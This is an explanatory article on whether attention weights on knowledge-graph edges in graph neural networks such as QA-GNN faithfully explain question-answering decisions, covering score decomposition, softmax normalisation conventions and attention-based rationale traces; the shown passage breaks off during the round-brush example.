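# Attention weights on graph edges as a measure of which connections matter to a model's decision

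## What are attention weights on graph edges, and what would it take for them to explain a decision?

An attention weight on a graph edge is a number between 0 and 1 that a neural network computes for a connection between two items to set how strongly information passes along it. These networks work on data with explicit connections, such as molecules, citation records, road maps and databases of facts. Because each weight belongs to one identifiable connection, developers often show users the most heavily weighted connections as the reasons for the network's answer. Whether those connections explain the answer depends partly on what experiments show and partly on what "explain" means.

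### Facts as a graph

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. In a knowledge graph, nodes represent entities or concepts, and each edge is labeled with a relation type, which is the way its two nodes are related. An edge together with its two nodes is one fact, such as (ice, HasProperty, cold), an example that *KagNet* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2019) takes from ConceptNet, a large knowledge graph of everyday facts. *QA-GNN* (Yasunaga, Ren and colleagues, 2021) used a version of ConceptNet with 799,273 nodes and 2,487,810 edges for its question-answering model.

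One example in that paper is a multiple-choice question that mentions an elevator and a basement and has "office building" among its answer choices. Three facts would help, written here with illustrative labels in ConceptNet's style: (elevator, AtLocation, building), (basement, AtLocation, building) and (office building, IsA, building). The node *building* links what the question mentions to the answer, so *elevator* and *office building* are two edges apart. Edges have a direction, and the last one runs from *office building* to *building*, so information can't flow along it from *building* to *office building*. Developers commonly add a reversed copy of every edge to solve this.

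### How information moves along edges

A graph neural network keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for every node. It updates each vector by combining it with messages from neighboring nodes. This scheme is called message passing, and Wu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Graph Neural Networks for Natural Language Processing*, regard most graph neural networks as versions of it.

Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, splits a single layer of message passing into three operations. First, the network turns each neighbour's vector into a message, possibly using the edge's label. Next, it combines the messages arriving at a node using an operation that ignores their order, such as a sum or a mean. Finally, it computes the node's new vector from its old vector and the combined message. All nodes share the same learned functions and update at once from the previous layer's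 vectors.

Because all nodes update simultaneously, a distant fact needs several layers to arrive. In the first layer, *building* receives a message from *elevator*, and *office building* receives one from *building*. But the second message is computed from the vector that *building* had at the start, before anything about elevators reached it. *Office building* first receives a trace of *elevator* in the second layer, mixed with whatever else *building* took in. In a network with L layers, each node's final vector depends only on nodes at most L edges away. Yasunaga and colleagues chose five layers because five worked best on their development questions. Their intuition was that five steps let information leave a node that represents the question, cross three edges of the knowledge graph and return.

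### From averaging to attention

The graph convolutional network, a widely used early design, combines messages by a fixed average in which a neighbour's weight depends only on how many edges the two nodes have. If *basement* and *roof* both send messages to *building* and have the same number of edges, they count equally, whatever the question is about.

Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, replaced the fixed coefficients with coefficients that the network computes from the nodes' own features. In the form of attention now most common, the network derives a vector called the query from the receiving node and a vector called the key from each sending node, both by learned transformations. It compares the query with each key, usually by a dot product, and the result is a raw number, the attention score. The softmax function then converts the scores of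 all the edges that lead into one node into attention weights:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_{k \in \mathcal{N}(i)} \exp(e_{ik})}$$

Here $e_{ij}$ is the attention score for the message from node $j$ to node $i$, $\mathcal{N}(i)$ is the set of nodes that send messages to $i$ (usually including $i$ itself), and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the weights at node $i$ add up to 1. The network multiplies each message by its weight and adds up the results.

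If three messages reach *building* with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax gives them weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, whereas a plain average would give each a third. If a fourth neighbour with a score of 2 is added, the first weight falls from 0.67 to 0.40, although neither its score nor its message has changed. An attention weight is therefore a share among the messages arriving at one node, so weights at different nodes cannot be compared directly. A weight of 0.1 is well below the even share among three neighbours but five times the even share among fifty.

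The original graph attention network computed the score differently. Veličković and colleagues transformed the two nodes' vectors, joined them end to end and passed them through a one-layer network, instead of using a separate query and key. They also ran several attention mechanisms, or heads, side by side in each layer. Each edge therefore has one weight per head per layer, and showing a single number for it requires choosing one weight or combining several.

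They tested on citation networks and graphs of interacting proteins, which have no relation types like ConceptNet's for the weights to take into account. They were tentative about explanation, writing that analysing the learned weights "may lead to benefits in interpretability", as it had in machine translation. Nine years later, Bahi describes the weights as "a first, if unreliable, handle on interpretability".

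### Answering questions with text and a graph

The question-answering models that made the most use of attention weights on graph edges share a design. *Scalable Multi-Hop Relational Reasoning for Knowledge-Aware Question Answering* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes it. The model processes each pair of a question and an answer choice separately. A text encoder, a language model already trained on large amounts of text, turns the pair into a vector. A retrieval step matches words in the pair to nodes of the knowledge graph and extracts a subgraph containing those nodes and others on short paths between them. A graph encoder, usually a graph neural network, turns the subgraph into a second vector. A scorer computes a single number from the two vectors, and the model picks the answer choice with the highest number.

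Training adjusts the parameters so that the correct choice scores higher than the others. The loss depends only on those scores, so it does not reward attention weights for being informative to a reader. Each choice has its own subgraph and its own set of weights, but the answer depends on how the choices' scores compare. An edge that raised every choice's score by the same amount would therefore not change the answer, however large its weight.

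The usual test was CommonsenseQA, a set of 12,102 questions with five answer choices each. Lin and colleagues quote one question, "Where do adults use glue sticks?", whose choices include classroom, desk drawer and the correct answer, office. The wrong choices are usually closely related to the question, and it is easy to imagine a sensible fact that links glue sticks to classrooms.

KagNet (2019), by Lin and colleagues, was the first model in the line of work that led to QA-GNN. It refined the node vectors by fixed averaging, ignoring relation types, and then ran a sequence model over each path of up to three edges between a concept in the question and a concept in the answer. It assigned attention weights to whole paths and to pairs of concepts. To explain an answer, Lin and colleagues took the pairs with the highest weights and looked at the one or two top-ranked paths for each. They claimed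 that these scores made the model "transparent and interpretable".

Listing paths takes a lot of computation because their number grows exponentially with their length. MHGRN, the 2020 model of Feng and colleagues, kept paths as the unit of explanation but passed messages along all paths up to a set length within a single layer, using a calculation that avoids listing them. The weight of a path depended on its sequence of relation types, the types of the nodes at its ends, and the question and answer text. After the model answered, a decoding step returned the path with the highest attention as evidence. Feng and colleagues had in mind paths such as the one from *child* by AtLocation to *classroom*, then by Synonym to *schoolroom*.

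QA-GNN (2021) returned to weights on single edges. Yasunaga and colleagues built on the graph attention network, made it sensitive to relation types, and added the question and answer choice to the graph as a single node, the context node. They then traced high weights outward from that node. In the example above, the trace led to *elevator* and *basement*, from both to *building*, and then to *office building*, the model's answer.

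These models are now obsolete for question answering. Yasunaga and colleagues compared them using the same text encoder and the same split of CommonsenseQA. The text encoder alone reached 68.7% accuracy, and it reached 69.0% with KagNet, 71.1% with MHGRN and 73.4% with QA-GNN. Even then, UnifiedQA, a language model about thirty times larger, scored 79.1% on the official leaderboard, while QA-GNN scored 76.1%.

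### What a heavy edge is evidence of

If a model answers "office building" and its interface highlights the edge between *basement* and *building* with a weight of 0.8, a user could interpret the highlight in several ways, which would need very different evidence to support them.

An attention weight of 0.8 on an edge could mean that the network multiplied the message on that edge by 0.8. Yasunaga and colleagues define the attention weight as the number that scales the message, so this claim is true by construction and no experiment could refute it.

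It could also mean that the edge influenced the output, so that the model would have scored the answer differently had the edge been missing or weaker. An edge suppression test checks this directly by removing or weakening the edge, running the model again and measuring the change. The weight alone cannot show whether the edge had this effect, because the scorer also receives the text encoder's vector and because information may travel through the graph by other routes. The Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *basement*, a web page of everyday statements about basements, cites ConceptNet for the statement that a basement can be at an office building. If the retrieved subgraph also held that direct edge, cutting the route through *building* might change very little.

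The highlight could also mean that the edge is a good reason for the answer. People judge that from what they know about basements, so they would reach the same verdict even if the model had ignored the edge.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, supply the standard terms for this difference. An explanation is plausible to the degree that it convinces people, and faithful to the degree that it reflects how the model reached its prediction. An explanation can have either property without the other, and they consider it dangerous to conflate the two. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes to be the model's reasoning. The worst case may be an explanation that convinces the judge but is unfaithful.

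This confusion is especially easy with knowledge graphs. Their edges are mostly true facts about familiar things, and retrieval keeps the ones that lie between the question and the answer. Almost any short path through the retrieved subgraph will look like an argument for the answer, so a plausible path is weak evidence that the right edges got the most weight.

Jacovi and Goldberg draw practical rules from the distinction. A test of faithfulness should not rely on human ratings, because raters can't see how the model works. If they could, they would not need the explanation. The test should not rely on the correct answers either, because a faithful method should explain the model's mistakes just as well as its correct predictions. When developers call a model "inherently interpretable", as they often had with attention, that claim needs the same tests as any other explanation. By this standard,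 the descriptions of KagNet and MHGRN as interpretable are hypotheses that still need testing, even though both models produce readable paths.

The tests that Jacovi and Goldberg describe for explanations of this type erase parts of the input. A researcher removes the parts that the explanation ranks highest and expects the decision to change, or removes the lowest-ranked parts and expects it to stay the same. These tests assume that the parts contribute independently of one another, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg report without endorsing. Graphs can easily violate it. If two routes from *basement* to *office building* carry the same information, removing either one may leave the answer unchanged, even though removing both changes it. A test that suppresses one edge at a time would then wrongly treat both routes as unimportant.

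Complete faithfulness is probably out of reach. An explanation is an approximation that loses information, so there will always be some input for which it doesn't match the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose assessing the degree to which a method is faithful for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs. On this view, a developer who displays heavily weighted edges would need to report how often removing them changes the answer, on which kinds of question, and how much more often than removing the same number of randomly chosen edges.

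## How do node features, node types and relations produce an attention weight?

QA-GNN, a model by Yasunaga and colleagues, computes an edge's attention weight from the two nodes' current vectors, their types, their relevance to the question, and the relation between them. It combines these inputs into a query for one node and a key for the other. The last steps are simple enough that anyone with the trained model can calculate how much each input added to an edge's attention score. The attention weight is harder to interpret because it also depends on the scores of the other edges it is normalized with, and QA-GNN normalizes over a different set of edges from most graph attention networks.

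### The inputs to a layer

For each answer choice, QA-GNN adds the context node to the retrieved subgraph and connects it to the entities mentioned in the question and in the choice, using a new relation type for each of the two groups. Every node has one of four types: context node (Z), question entity (Q), answer entity (A) or other (O). In the elevator example, *elevator* and *basement* would have type Q, *office building* type A, and *building*, which links them, type O.

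The network receives a node's type as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else. In the order Z, Q, A, O, the type of *building* is (0, 0, 0, 1). A learned linear map converts this list into a type embedding of 100 numbers. Multiplying a matrix by a one-hot vector selects one of the matrix's columns, so in effect the model learns one vector for each of the four types and looks it up.

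The relation on an edge also starts as a one-hot vector. Yasunaga and colleagues merged ConceptNet's 42 original relation types into 17, so the model treats merged relations as the same. A two-layer network turns the one-hot vectors for the relation and both node types into a relation embedding of 200 numbers. AtLocation can therefore have one embedding when it runs from a question entity to a node of type O, and another when it runs from a node of type O to an answer entity. The embedding does not depend on the entities, so an edge that places elevators in buildings gets the same embedding as one that places crabs in the sea if their node types match.

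The language model computes the relevance score by processing the question, the answer choice and the node's name together and estimating the probability of the name. Yasunaga and colleagues introduced this step because retrieval brings in many unhelpful nodes. In one of their examples, the subgraph included the off-topic nodes *holiday* and *river bank* and the overly generic nodes *human* and *place*. A small network expands the score from a single number to a vector of 100 numbers.

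Each node has a vector of 200 numbers, which every layer updates. The context node's vector starts from the text encoder's output for the question and the choice. The other nodes start from entity embeddings that Feng and colleagues made by running language models over the facts in ConceptNet. A linear map brings all these starting vectors to the same length. The node types, relation labels and relevance scores stay the same through all five layers.

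### Message, query and key

Let $s$ be the source node of an edge and $t$ its target. One layer of QA-GNN computes three vectors for the edge:

$$m_{st} = f_m(h_s, u_s, r_{st})$$

$$q_s = f_q(h_s, u_s, \rho_s)$$

$$k_{st} = f_k(h_t, u_t, \rho_t, r_{st})$$

Here $m_{st}$ is the message, $q_s$ the query and $k_{st}$ the key. The inputs are the node vectors $h$, the type embeddings $u$, the relation embedding $r_{st}$ and the embedded relevance scores $\rho$. Each function concatenates its inputs and applies a learned linear map. Yasunaga and colleagues write the key as $k_t$, but it depends on the relation embedding, so a target node has a separate key for each incoming edge.

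| Vector | Computed from | Length of input | Length of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type embedding $u_t$ | one-hot type | 4 | 100 |
| Relation embedding $r_{st}$ | one-hot relation, both one-hot types | number of relations + 8 | 200 |
| Embedded relevance $\rho_t$ | relevance score | 1 | 100 |
| Message $m_{st}$ | $h_s, u_s, r_{st}$ | 500 | 200 |
| Query $q_s$ | $h_s, u_s, \rho_s$ | 400 | 200 |
| Key $k_{st}$ | $h_t, u_t, \rho_t, r_{st}$ | 600 | 200 |

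The only information about the target in the message is its type, which enters through the relation embedding. If *building* sends messages along the same relation to two targets of the same type, the messages are identical and only their attention weights can differ. Within a layer, the relevance score can change how much weight a message gets but not its content, while the relation affects both.

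The attention score $\gamma_{st}$ is the dot product of the query and the key, divided by the square root of their length $D$, and the softmax turns the scores into weights:

$$\gamma_{st} = \frac{q_s^{\top} k_{st}}{\sqrt{D}}, \qquad \alpha_{st} = \frac{e^{\gamma_{st}}}{\sum_{v \in O(s)} e^{\gamma_{sv}}}$$

The set $O(s)$ contains the source and its neighbours. Dot products tend to grow with the dimension $D$ of the vectors, and very large scores would give one edge nearly all of the weight. Dividing by $\sqrt{D}$ counteracts this growth. With $D = 200$, the divisor is about 14.1, so a difference of 14.1 between two dot products becomes a difference of 1 between their scores.

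The layer then updates the target by adding up the weighted messages from its neighbours and itself:

$$h_t^{(\ell+1)} = f_n\Big(\sum_{s \in \mathcal{N}_t \cup \{t\}} \alpha_{st}\, m_{st}\Big) + h_t^{(\ell)}$$

The function $f_n$ is another two-layer network, and $\ell$ is the layer number. The layer adds the node's old vector back at the end, so the node keeps its existing information even when the incoming messages are weak.

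QA-GNN takes the query from the source node and the key from the target node, the reverse of the usual arrangement. In most attention models, "A attends to B" means that A receives information from B, but in QA-GNN's equations it means that A sends information to B. So when Yasunaga and colleagues write that *building* attends to *office building*, the equations imply that they mean the message from *building* to *office building*. If the graph also has a reversed copy of that edge, the message in the other direction has its own weight, which could be very different.

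### Splitting the score into parts

The map that produces the key is linear, so it is possible to separate the key into one piece for each input. Let $K_h$, $K_u$, $K_\rho$ and $K_r$ be the blocks of the map's matrix that multiply the node vector, the type embedding, the embedded relevance score and the relation embedding, and let $b$ be a constant vector, if the map has one. Then:

$$\gamma_{st} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}\Big(q_s^{\top} K_h h_t + q_s^{\top} K_u u_t + q_s^{\top} K_\rho \rho_t + q_s^{\top} K_r r_{st} + q_s^{\top} b\Big)$$

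This form of the score follows directly from Yasunaga and colleagues' definitions, although they do not write it this way. The first four terms are the parts of the score due to the target's features, its type, its relevance and the relation. The parts add up exactly to the score.

This example uses made-up numbers and assumes that there is no constant vector. $D$ is 4, so the divisor is 2. The source is *building*, and it has three options: *office building*, *basement* and itself, since the softmax in QA-GNN includes the source. The first four columns of numbers are the parts of each dot product before the division.

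| Target | Features | Type | Relevance | Relation | Dot product | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *office building* | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0.665 |
| *basement* | 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 2 | 1 | 0.245 |
| *building* (itself) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.090 |

If a different relation joined *building* to *basement*, and its embedding matched the query better, the relation part might be 2 instead of −2. The other inputs to the scores would stay the same in the first layer, because the nodes' starting vectors don't depend on the relations in the subgraph. The dot product for *basement* would rise to 6 and its score to 3. The weights would then be 0.259 for *office building*, 0.705 for *basement* and 0.035 for *building* itself.

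The weight on the edge to *office building* has fallen by more than half, so *office building* now receives the same message at 39% of its former strength. But the edge's own score is still 2, so the lower weight does not mean that *office building* has become a worse match for *building*.

The ratio between two weights from the same source is more stable than the weights themselves. It equals the exponential of the difference between their scores, so it depends only on those two edges. The edge to *office building* has about 7.4 times the weight of the self-connection both before and after the change. Each part of the score multiplies these ratios by some factor. The relation part for *basement* rose by 4, or 2 after the division, so the weight on its edge grew by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4, relative to each of the other two. This factor is a better measure of the relation's effect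 on an attention weight than the weight itself.

A part of the score has no effect on the weights when it is the same for every competing edge. If a source and all its neighbours have type O, the type part adds the same amount to every score and cancels in the softmax. The constant term $q_s^{\top} b$ always cancels. The effect of a part therefore depends on how much it varies between the competing edges, not on how large it is.

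Every part of the score contains the source node's query, so AtLocation doesn't add a fixed amount wherever it occurs. It could raise the score of an edge from *elevator* and lower the score of an edge from *crab*. The relation part also includes some information about node types, because the relation embedding takes both types as input.

After the first layer, features, types and relations are less cleanly separated, because the target's vector has absorbed messages from its neighbours that contained types and relations. In the fifth layer, what the formula treats as the target's features may depend heavily on relations elsewhere in the graph. The split accurately describes one step of the computation, but it isn't enough on its own to trace the weight back to the original facts.

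### Which edges compete with each other

QA-GNN's softmax normalizes attention weights over the nodes that one source can send to, which are its neighbours and itself. The ordinary graph attention network normalizes over the edges that enter one target. An edge's weight is therefore a share of its source's outgoing attention in QA-GNN, but a share of its target's incoming attention in the ordinary network. A picture of the weighted graph would look the same in both cases.

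The difference is clearest when all the scores are equal. Under QA-GNN's formula, a source with 2 options gives each a weight of 0.5, and a source with 50 options gives each a weight of 0.02. If both send a message to the same target, the first message has 25 times the weight of the second. The ordinary graph attention network would weight the two messages equally, because they have equal scores and enter the same node.

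DGL, a software library for graph neural networks, can normalise scores by target or by source. The default is by target, which its documentation describes as the form used in the graph attention network and in the Transformer, the architecture behind most language models. The documentation gives an example with three nodes, numbered 0 to 2. Node 0 sends to all three nodes, node 1 sends to itself and node 2, and node 2 sends only to itself. All six edges have a score of 1. When the softmax runs by target, the edge from node 0 to itself gets a weight of 1, because no other edge enters node 0, and the edge from node 2 to itself gets 0.33. When it runs by source, the two weights swap, so the same scores can give an edge either the highest weight or one of the lowest, depending on the convention.

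Normalising by source also means that the weights on a node's incoming messages need not add up to 1 in QA-GNN, whereas in an ordinary graph attention network they always do. If all scores are equal, a node that receives messages from three sources with 2, 2 and 50 outgoing edges has a total incoming weight of 1.02. If each source had 50 outgoing edges, the total would be only 0.06. The total therefore depends on how many neighbours send messages to the node and how many outgoing edges those neighbours have.

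A trace of heavy edges usually begins at the context node, whose edge weights depend partly on how many entities the question and answer choice mention. If they mention three, the context node has four options, and equal scores give each a weight of 0.25. If they mention ten, it has eleven options, and each gets 0.09. A threshold of 0.2 would keep all of the context node's edges in the first case and none in the second, so using one threshold across questions would partly select for questions with few entities.

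Deleting an edge raises other weights, and the normalisation convention determines which ones. QA-GNN normalises over the messages each node sends, so deleting the edge from *building* to *basement* raises the weights on the other messages from *building* and directly changes what *office building* receives. With normalisation by target, the same deletion would instead raise the weights on the other messages arriving at *basement*.

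*GreaseLM* (2022), a question-answering model that also uses type embeddings, relation embeddings and a linear message, describes its attention weights as scaling each neighbour's message "by its importance". That description would be accurate for QA-GNN in a narrow sense, since a message with a weight of 0.02 is scaled down more than one with a weight of 0.5. But if the two edges have the same score, their queries and keys match equally well, and the weights differ only because of the number of alternatives at each source. A user who takes "importance" to describe the fact on the edge would therefore misread the weight.

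### How other networks use types and relations

The original graph attention network, which has no separate query and key, has a simpler score. Veličković and colleagues use the same matrix $W$ for both nodes and take the dot product of the joined vectors with a single learned vector. A dot product with two joined vectors is the sum of two shorter dot products, so the score is:

$$e_{ij} = \mathrm{LeakyReLU}\big(a_1^{\top} W h_i + a_2^{\top} W h_j\big)$$

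Here $i$ is the receiving node, $j$ is the sending node, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two halves of the learned vector. PyTorch Geometric, another software library for graph neural networks, uses this shortcut in *Source code for torch_geometric.nn.conv.gat_conv*, adding a number for the source to a number for the target instead of joining the vectors. Because the two nodes' parts are added rather than multiplied together as in QA-GNN, the senders rank in the same order for every receiver.

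LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and, in this network, multiplies negative numbers by 0.2. It turns sums of −1 and −5 into scores of −0.2 and −1, which reduces the ratio between the two weights from about 55 to about 2.2. The same difference between two senders therefore affects the weights less when the sums are negative. QA-GNN applies no such function to the score, so a given difference always has the same effect.

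This score doesn't use relations, but they are easy to add. DGL's *Torch modules for graph attention networks(GAT)* describes a layer that concatenates a transformed edge vector with the two node vectors before taking the dot product. This adds a third term to the score that depends only on the edge, so each relation contributes a fixed amount before the LeakyReLU, whichever nodes it connects. In QA-GNN, that amount also depends on the source node's query.

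*Relational graph-driven differential denoising and diffusion attention fusion* (2026) uses the same kind of score in a model that recognises emotions in conversations. Its relations include self-loops, forward edges and backward edges. The relation enters the score but not the message, which contains only the sending node's transformed vector, so all of the relation's direct influence in such a layer passes through the attention weight. QA-GNN also puts the relation in the message, so changing a relation can alter what a target node receives even if every weight stays the same. The weights in QA-GNN therefore don't capture all of the relations' influence.

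Hu, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Heterogeneous Graph Transformer*, gave types and relations a larger role. Their graph of academic publishing had 179 million nodes and 2 billion edges. The nodes were papers, authors, institutions, venues and fields of study. A paper's features come from its text, while an institution's may come from the scholars who work there. Hu and colleagues argued against using a single matrix for all nodes, as the original graph attention network does, because such different features don't follow the same distribution.

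Their network has a separate linear map for each node type. It computes a key $k_s$ from the source with the map for the source's type, and a query $q_t$ from the target with the map for the target's type. Each relation also has its own matrix $W_r$, which sits between the two. For one attention head, in simplified notation, the score is:

$$\gamma_{st} = \frac{\mu}{\sqrt{d}}\; k_s^{\top} W_r\, q_t$$

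The model learns a factor $\mu$ for each combination of source type, relation and target type, and $d$ is the vector dimension, which sets the scale. The softmax runs over all the edges that enter the target, whatever their relations, so their weights sum to 1 and a larger weight on one edge leaves less for the others.

In QA-GNN the relation adds a term to the score, while in the Heterogeneous Graph Transformer it changes how the network compares the two nodes. If two competing edges have the same relation and the same node types, replacing the relation on both with another shifts both QA-GNN scores by the same amount when the node vectors are held fixed, so the ratio between the weights doesn't change. In the Heterogeneous Graph Transformer, the same replacement can reverse the order of the weights. For example, suppose a target has query (1, 0) and two sources have keys (1, 0) and (0,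 1), leaving out the scaling factor. A relation whose matrix leaves vectors unchanged gives scores of 1 and 0, and a relation whose matrix swaps the two coordinates gives 0 and 1. The relation can therefore determine which features of a neighbour count, as well as how much edges of its kind count overall.

It makes little sense to split the score into a relation part and a feature part in this design, because the two multiply each other. The factor $\mu$, which Hu and colleagues describe as the general significance of a combination of types, also multiplies the score instead of adding to it. If $\mu$ doubles, a score of 1 becomes 2 and a score of −1 becomes −2, so an edge with a negative score loses weight relative to an edge with a score of 0. A higher $\mu$ therefore increases the differences between the scores of edges with that combination of types, but doesn't necessarily give those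 edges more weight.

Separate maps for types and relations also help when some relations are rare. In the academic graph, "the first author of" and "the second author of" both connect an author to a paper. They share the maps for authors and papers and differ only in the relation's matrix and factor, so what the network learns about authors from one relation carries over to the other. QA-GNN shares even more, since all of its relations use the same functions and differ only in their embeddings. Yasunaga and colleagues note that its running time therefore doesn't grow with the number of relations.

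*GraphLit* (2026) describes the Heterogeneous Graph Transformer as background for a study of literature, in which the nodes are characters and segments of text. *What Carries Architectural Signal?* (2026) uses it on graphs of software code, where the separate parameters let an edge from a folder to its contents have a different weight from an edge between two files that depend on each other. The node types and relations in these graphs have little in common with ConceptNet's, so the attention mechanism has to learn from scratch how much weight to give each of them.

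### How much each input added to accuracy

In 2021, Yasunaga and colleagues ran an ablation on QA-GNN, removing its inputs one at a time to test whether the model benefited from them. The full model's accuracy was 76.54% on the development questions of their CommonsenseQA split. Accuracy fell to 75.41% without node types, 75.61% without relations and 75.56% without relevance scores.

Each removal lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. The reported spread in the full model's accuracy was ±0.21 points, so the losses are probably real, but the differences between the three are too small to rank the inputs. When Yasunaga and colleagues changed only the number of layers from five, accuracy ranged from 75.06% to 76.34%, so a poor choice of depth could reduce accuracy more than removing any one input. Removing the edges between the context node and the rest of the graph lowered accuracy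 to 74.81%, a larger drop than from any of the three removals.

The text encoder alone scored 73.07% on the same questions, so the full graph component added about 3.5 points. With relation types removed, it still added about 2.5 points. Most of the graph's benefit therefore did not depend on whether an edge was labelled AtLocation or IsA. Explanations that present each edge as a labelled fact can mislead, because readers will naturally assume that the label was part of the reason for the model's decision.

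These results don't isolate the effect of node types and relations on attention weights, because Yasunaga and colleagues removed each input from the attention and the message together. The relation enters both, so the 0.93-point loss in accuracy from removing it could have come from poorer weights, less informative messages or both. The same applies to node types. Removing the relation from the key while leaving it in the message would have separated the two explanations.

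Relevance is a partial exception, because the published equations use it in the query and the key but not in the message. If the ablated model worked on the same subgraphs as the full one, the loss of 0.98 points must have come through the attention weights. Yasunaga and colleagues also compared the two versions on test questions with different numbers of entities. With ten entities or fewer, relevance scores raised accuracy from 72.8% to 73.4%. With more than ten, where subgraphs averaged 160 nodes instead of 90, accuracy rose from 71.5% to 73.5%. We would expect this if relevance helps the softmax favour useful nodes, since larger subgraphs contain more irrelevant ones. One number per node also seems to have been enough. When they replaced the relevance score with a full vector from the language model, accuracy on the development questions was 76.31%, and using both gave 76.52%.

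## How are the weights used to filter a graph and present a rationale?

A system such as QA-GNN starts with a knowledge graph of millions of edges and shows the user only a handful. It removes nodes before the graph network runs, scales down some messages during the computation, and leaves most of the remaining edges out of the display. An edge can be missing from the rationale because of any of these steps, but only removal before the network runs guarantees that the edge had no effect on the network's output.

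### Pruning, down-weighting and display

Yasunaga and colleagues prune the graph with relevance scores, not attention weights. For each answer choice, they retrieve the nodes on paths of up to two edges between the entities mentioned in the question and the choice, and keep the 200 nodes with the highest relevance scores. Allowing three edges would have brought in more than 400 nodes on average, whereas the two-edge subgraphs averaged fewer than 200 even for questions with many entities. The limit therefore probably removed nothing for many questions. Any nodes it did remove send no messages and have no attention weights.

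Attention weights act later, by scaling messages. A low weight weakens a message without removing it, because the exponentials in the softmax are always positive. An edge whose score is 10 below the highest score at the same node still gets about 0.005% of the highest weight. Small weights can also add up. If a node receives one message with a weight of 0.5 and fifty with weights of 0.01, a display that hides every weight below 0.1 would show only one edge, although the fifty hidden edges have the same total weight.

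The softmax gives every edge a nonzero weight, so whoever builds the display has to choose a rule for leaving edges out. A threshold may return no edges. A top-k rule, which keeps the k heaviest edges, always returns k of them, even if all the weights are equal and the choice is arbitrary. In both cases, the hidden edges took part in the computation, so their absence from the display doesn't mean the model ignored them.

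### Attention with exact zeros

Some networks replace the softmax with a function that can give an edge a weight of exactly zero. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Graph Clustering via Scale Contraction and Graph Structure Learning*, use one called α-entmax. To avoid confusion with the attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$, its parameter appears here as $\beta$:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \big[\max\{0,\ (\beta - 1)\,e_{ij} - \tau\}\big]^{1/(\beta - 1)}, \qquad 1 < \beta < 2$$

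The network calculates $\tau$ separately for each node so that the node's weights add up to 1. Any edge with a score of $\tau/(\beta-1)$ or less gets a weight of zero. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With $\beta = 1.5$, α-entmax gives 0.83, 0.17 and 0, and the cut-off is a score of about 0.18. The cut-off depends on all the scores at the node, so if all three edges had a score of 0, each would get a third of the weight. A weight of zero therefore means that an edge scored too far below the others at its node, and the same score could get a positive weight at another node.

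Exact zeros make it much easier to support the claim that an edge doesn't affect the output. Deleting an edge with zero weight leaves $\tau$ and the other weights unchanged, whereas deleting any edge under a softmax raises the weights of the edges normalized with it. If an edge has zero weight in every head and layer, and the model doesn't use it anywhere else, deleting it cannot change the output.

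Liu and colleagues' network also uses edges to compute the attention scores. Each edge in their graphs comes with a given weight, and its attention score includes its share of the total given weight at its node. Deleting an edge therefore changes the scores of the other edges at that node, even if the deleted edge had an attention weight of zero.

Their goal was to sort nodes into clusters, not to explain predictions. During training, they multiply each given edge weight by the average of the attention weights in the two directions. This removes edges with zero attention both ways, which they regard as noise. Better clusters would support removing these edges, but would not show that an edge with a weight of 0.83 contributed more than one with a weight of 0.17.

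### How QA-GNN's traces work

Yasunaga and colleagues explain an answer by using best-first search to trace high attention weights through the graph. This method keeps a list of candidate edges, follows the most promising one, adds the edges that leave the node it reaches, and repeats. The search starts at the context node, moves to entities from the question, and continues to other nodes or to entities from the answer choice.

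In the elevator example, the branches through *elevator* and *basement* meet at *building* before the trace reaches *office building*, so the result is a small subgraph rather than a single path. Yasunaga and colleagues see this as an advantage over the individual paths of KagNet and MHGRN.

Their other example has *crab* in the question and *salt water* as the answer choice. They run two searches from the context node, one through *crab* and one through *salt water*. The searches meet at *sea* and *ocean*, which link the question to the answer.

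The graph's construction determined much of the shape of these traces before the network computed any weights. The context node connects only to entities mentioned in the question or the choice, so every trace must begin with one of them. Because retrieval spans two edges, every other node in the subgraph lies between two mentioned entities. If any retrieved nodes connect *crab* with *salt water*, a search from both sides can find one, and the weights determined only which one it found. To judge that choice, a reader would need to know which other connecting nodes were available and how much weight their edges had.

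The search also has to compare weights from different sources, although QA-GNN normalises each source's outgoing weights separately. If *basement* has 40 outgoing edges, an edge with a weight of 0.2 has eight times the even share. But if *elevator* has 4 outgoing edges with equal scores, each gets a weight of 0.25, so a search that ranks candidates by weight would follow all four before the *basement* edge.

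### Which way the information flows

QA-GNN's weights scale what a source node sends, so a trace outward from the context node shows how information about the question spreads into the graph. It doesn't identify the nodes that informed the context node. The weight therefore doesn't establish that the model used *elevator* to reach its answer, though a user who reads that the context node "attends to" *elevator* will probably conclude that it did.

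The outward trace is still relevant to the answer because QA-GNN scores each choice using the text encoder's vector, the context node's final vector, and a pooled vector that combines the final vectors of the knowledge graph nodes. Information that reaches the *office building* node can affect the score through the pooled vector.

Tracing what influenced the context node would require searching in the opposite direction, from the messages it receives in the fifth layer to the messages their senders received in the fourth, and so on. Ranking those messages by weight would again mean comparing weights from different sources.

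The choice of layers also matters for outward traces. All nodes update at once, so information needs three successive layers to travel from the context node through *elevator* and *building* to *office building*. Three weights from a single layer would not describe that path. The description of the two traces doesn't specify which layers the weights came from.

### The round brush and the double negative

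Yasunaga and colleagues also looked at how the weights change when a question changes. In their main example, the question is what a round brush is an example of "if it is not used for hair", with *hair brush* and *art supply* as choices. In the first layer, the context node's weights are spread over *hair* and *round brush*. In the last layer, its weight is high on *round brush* and low on *hair*. QA-GNN correctly picks *art supply*.

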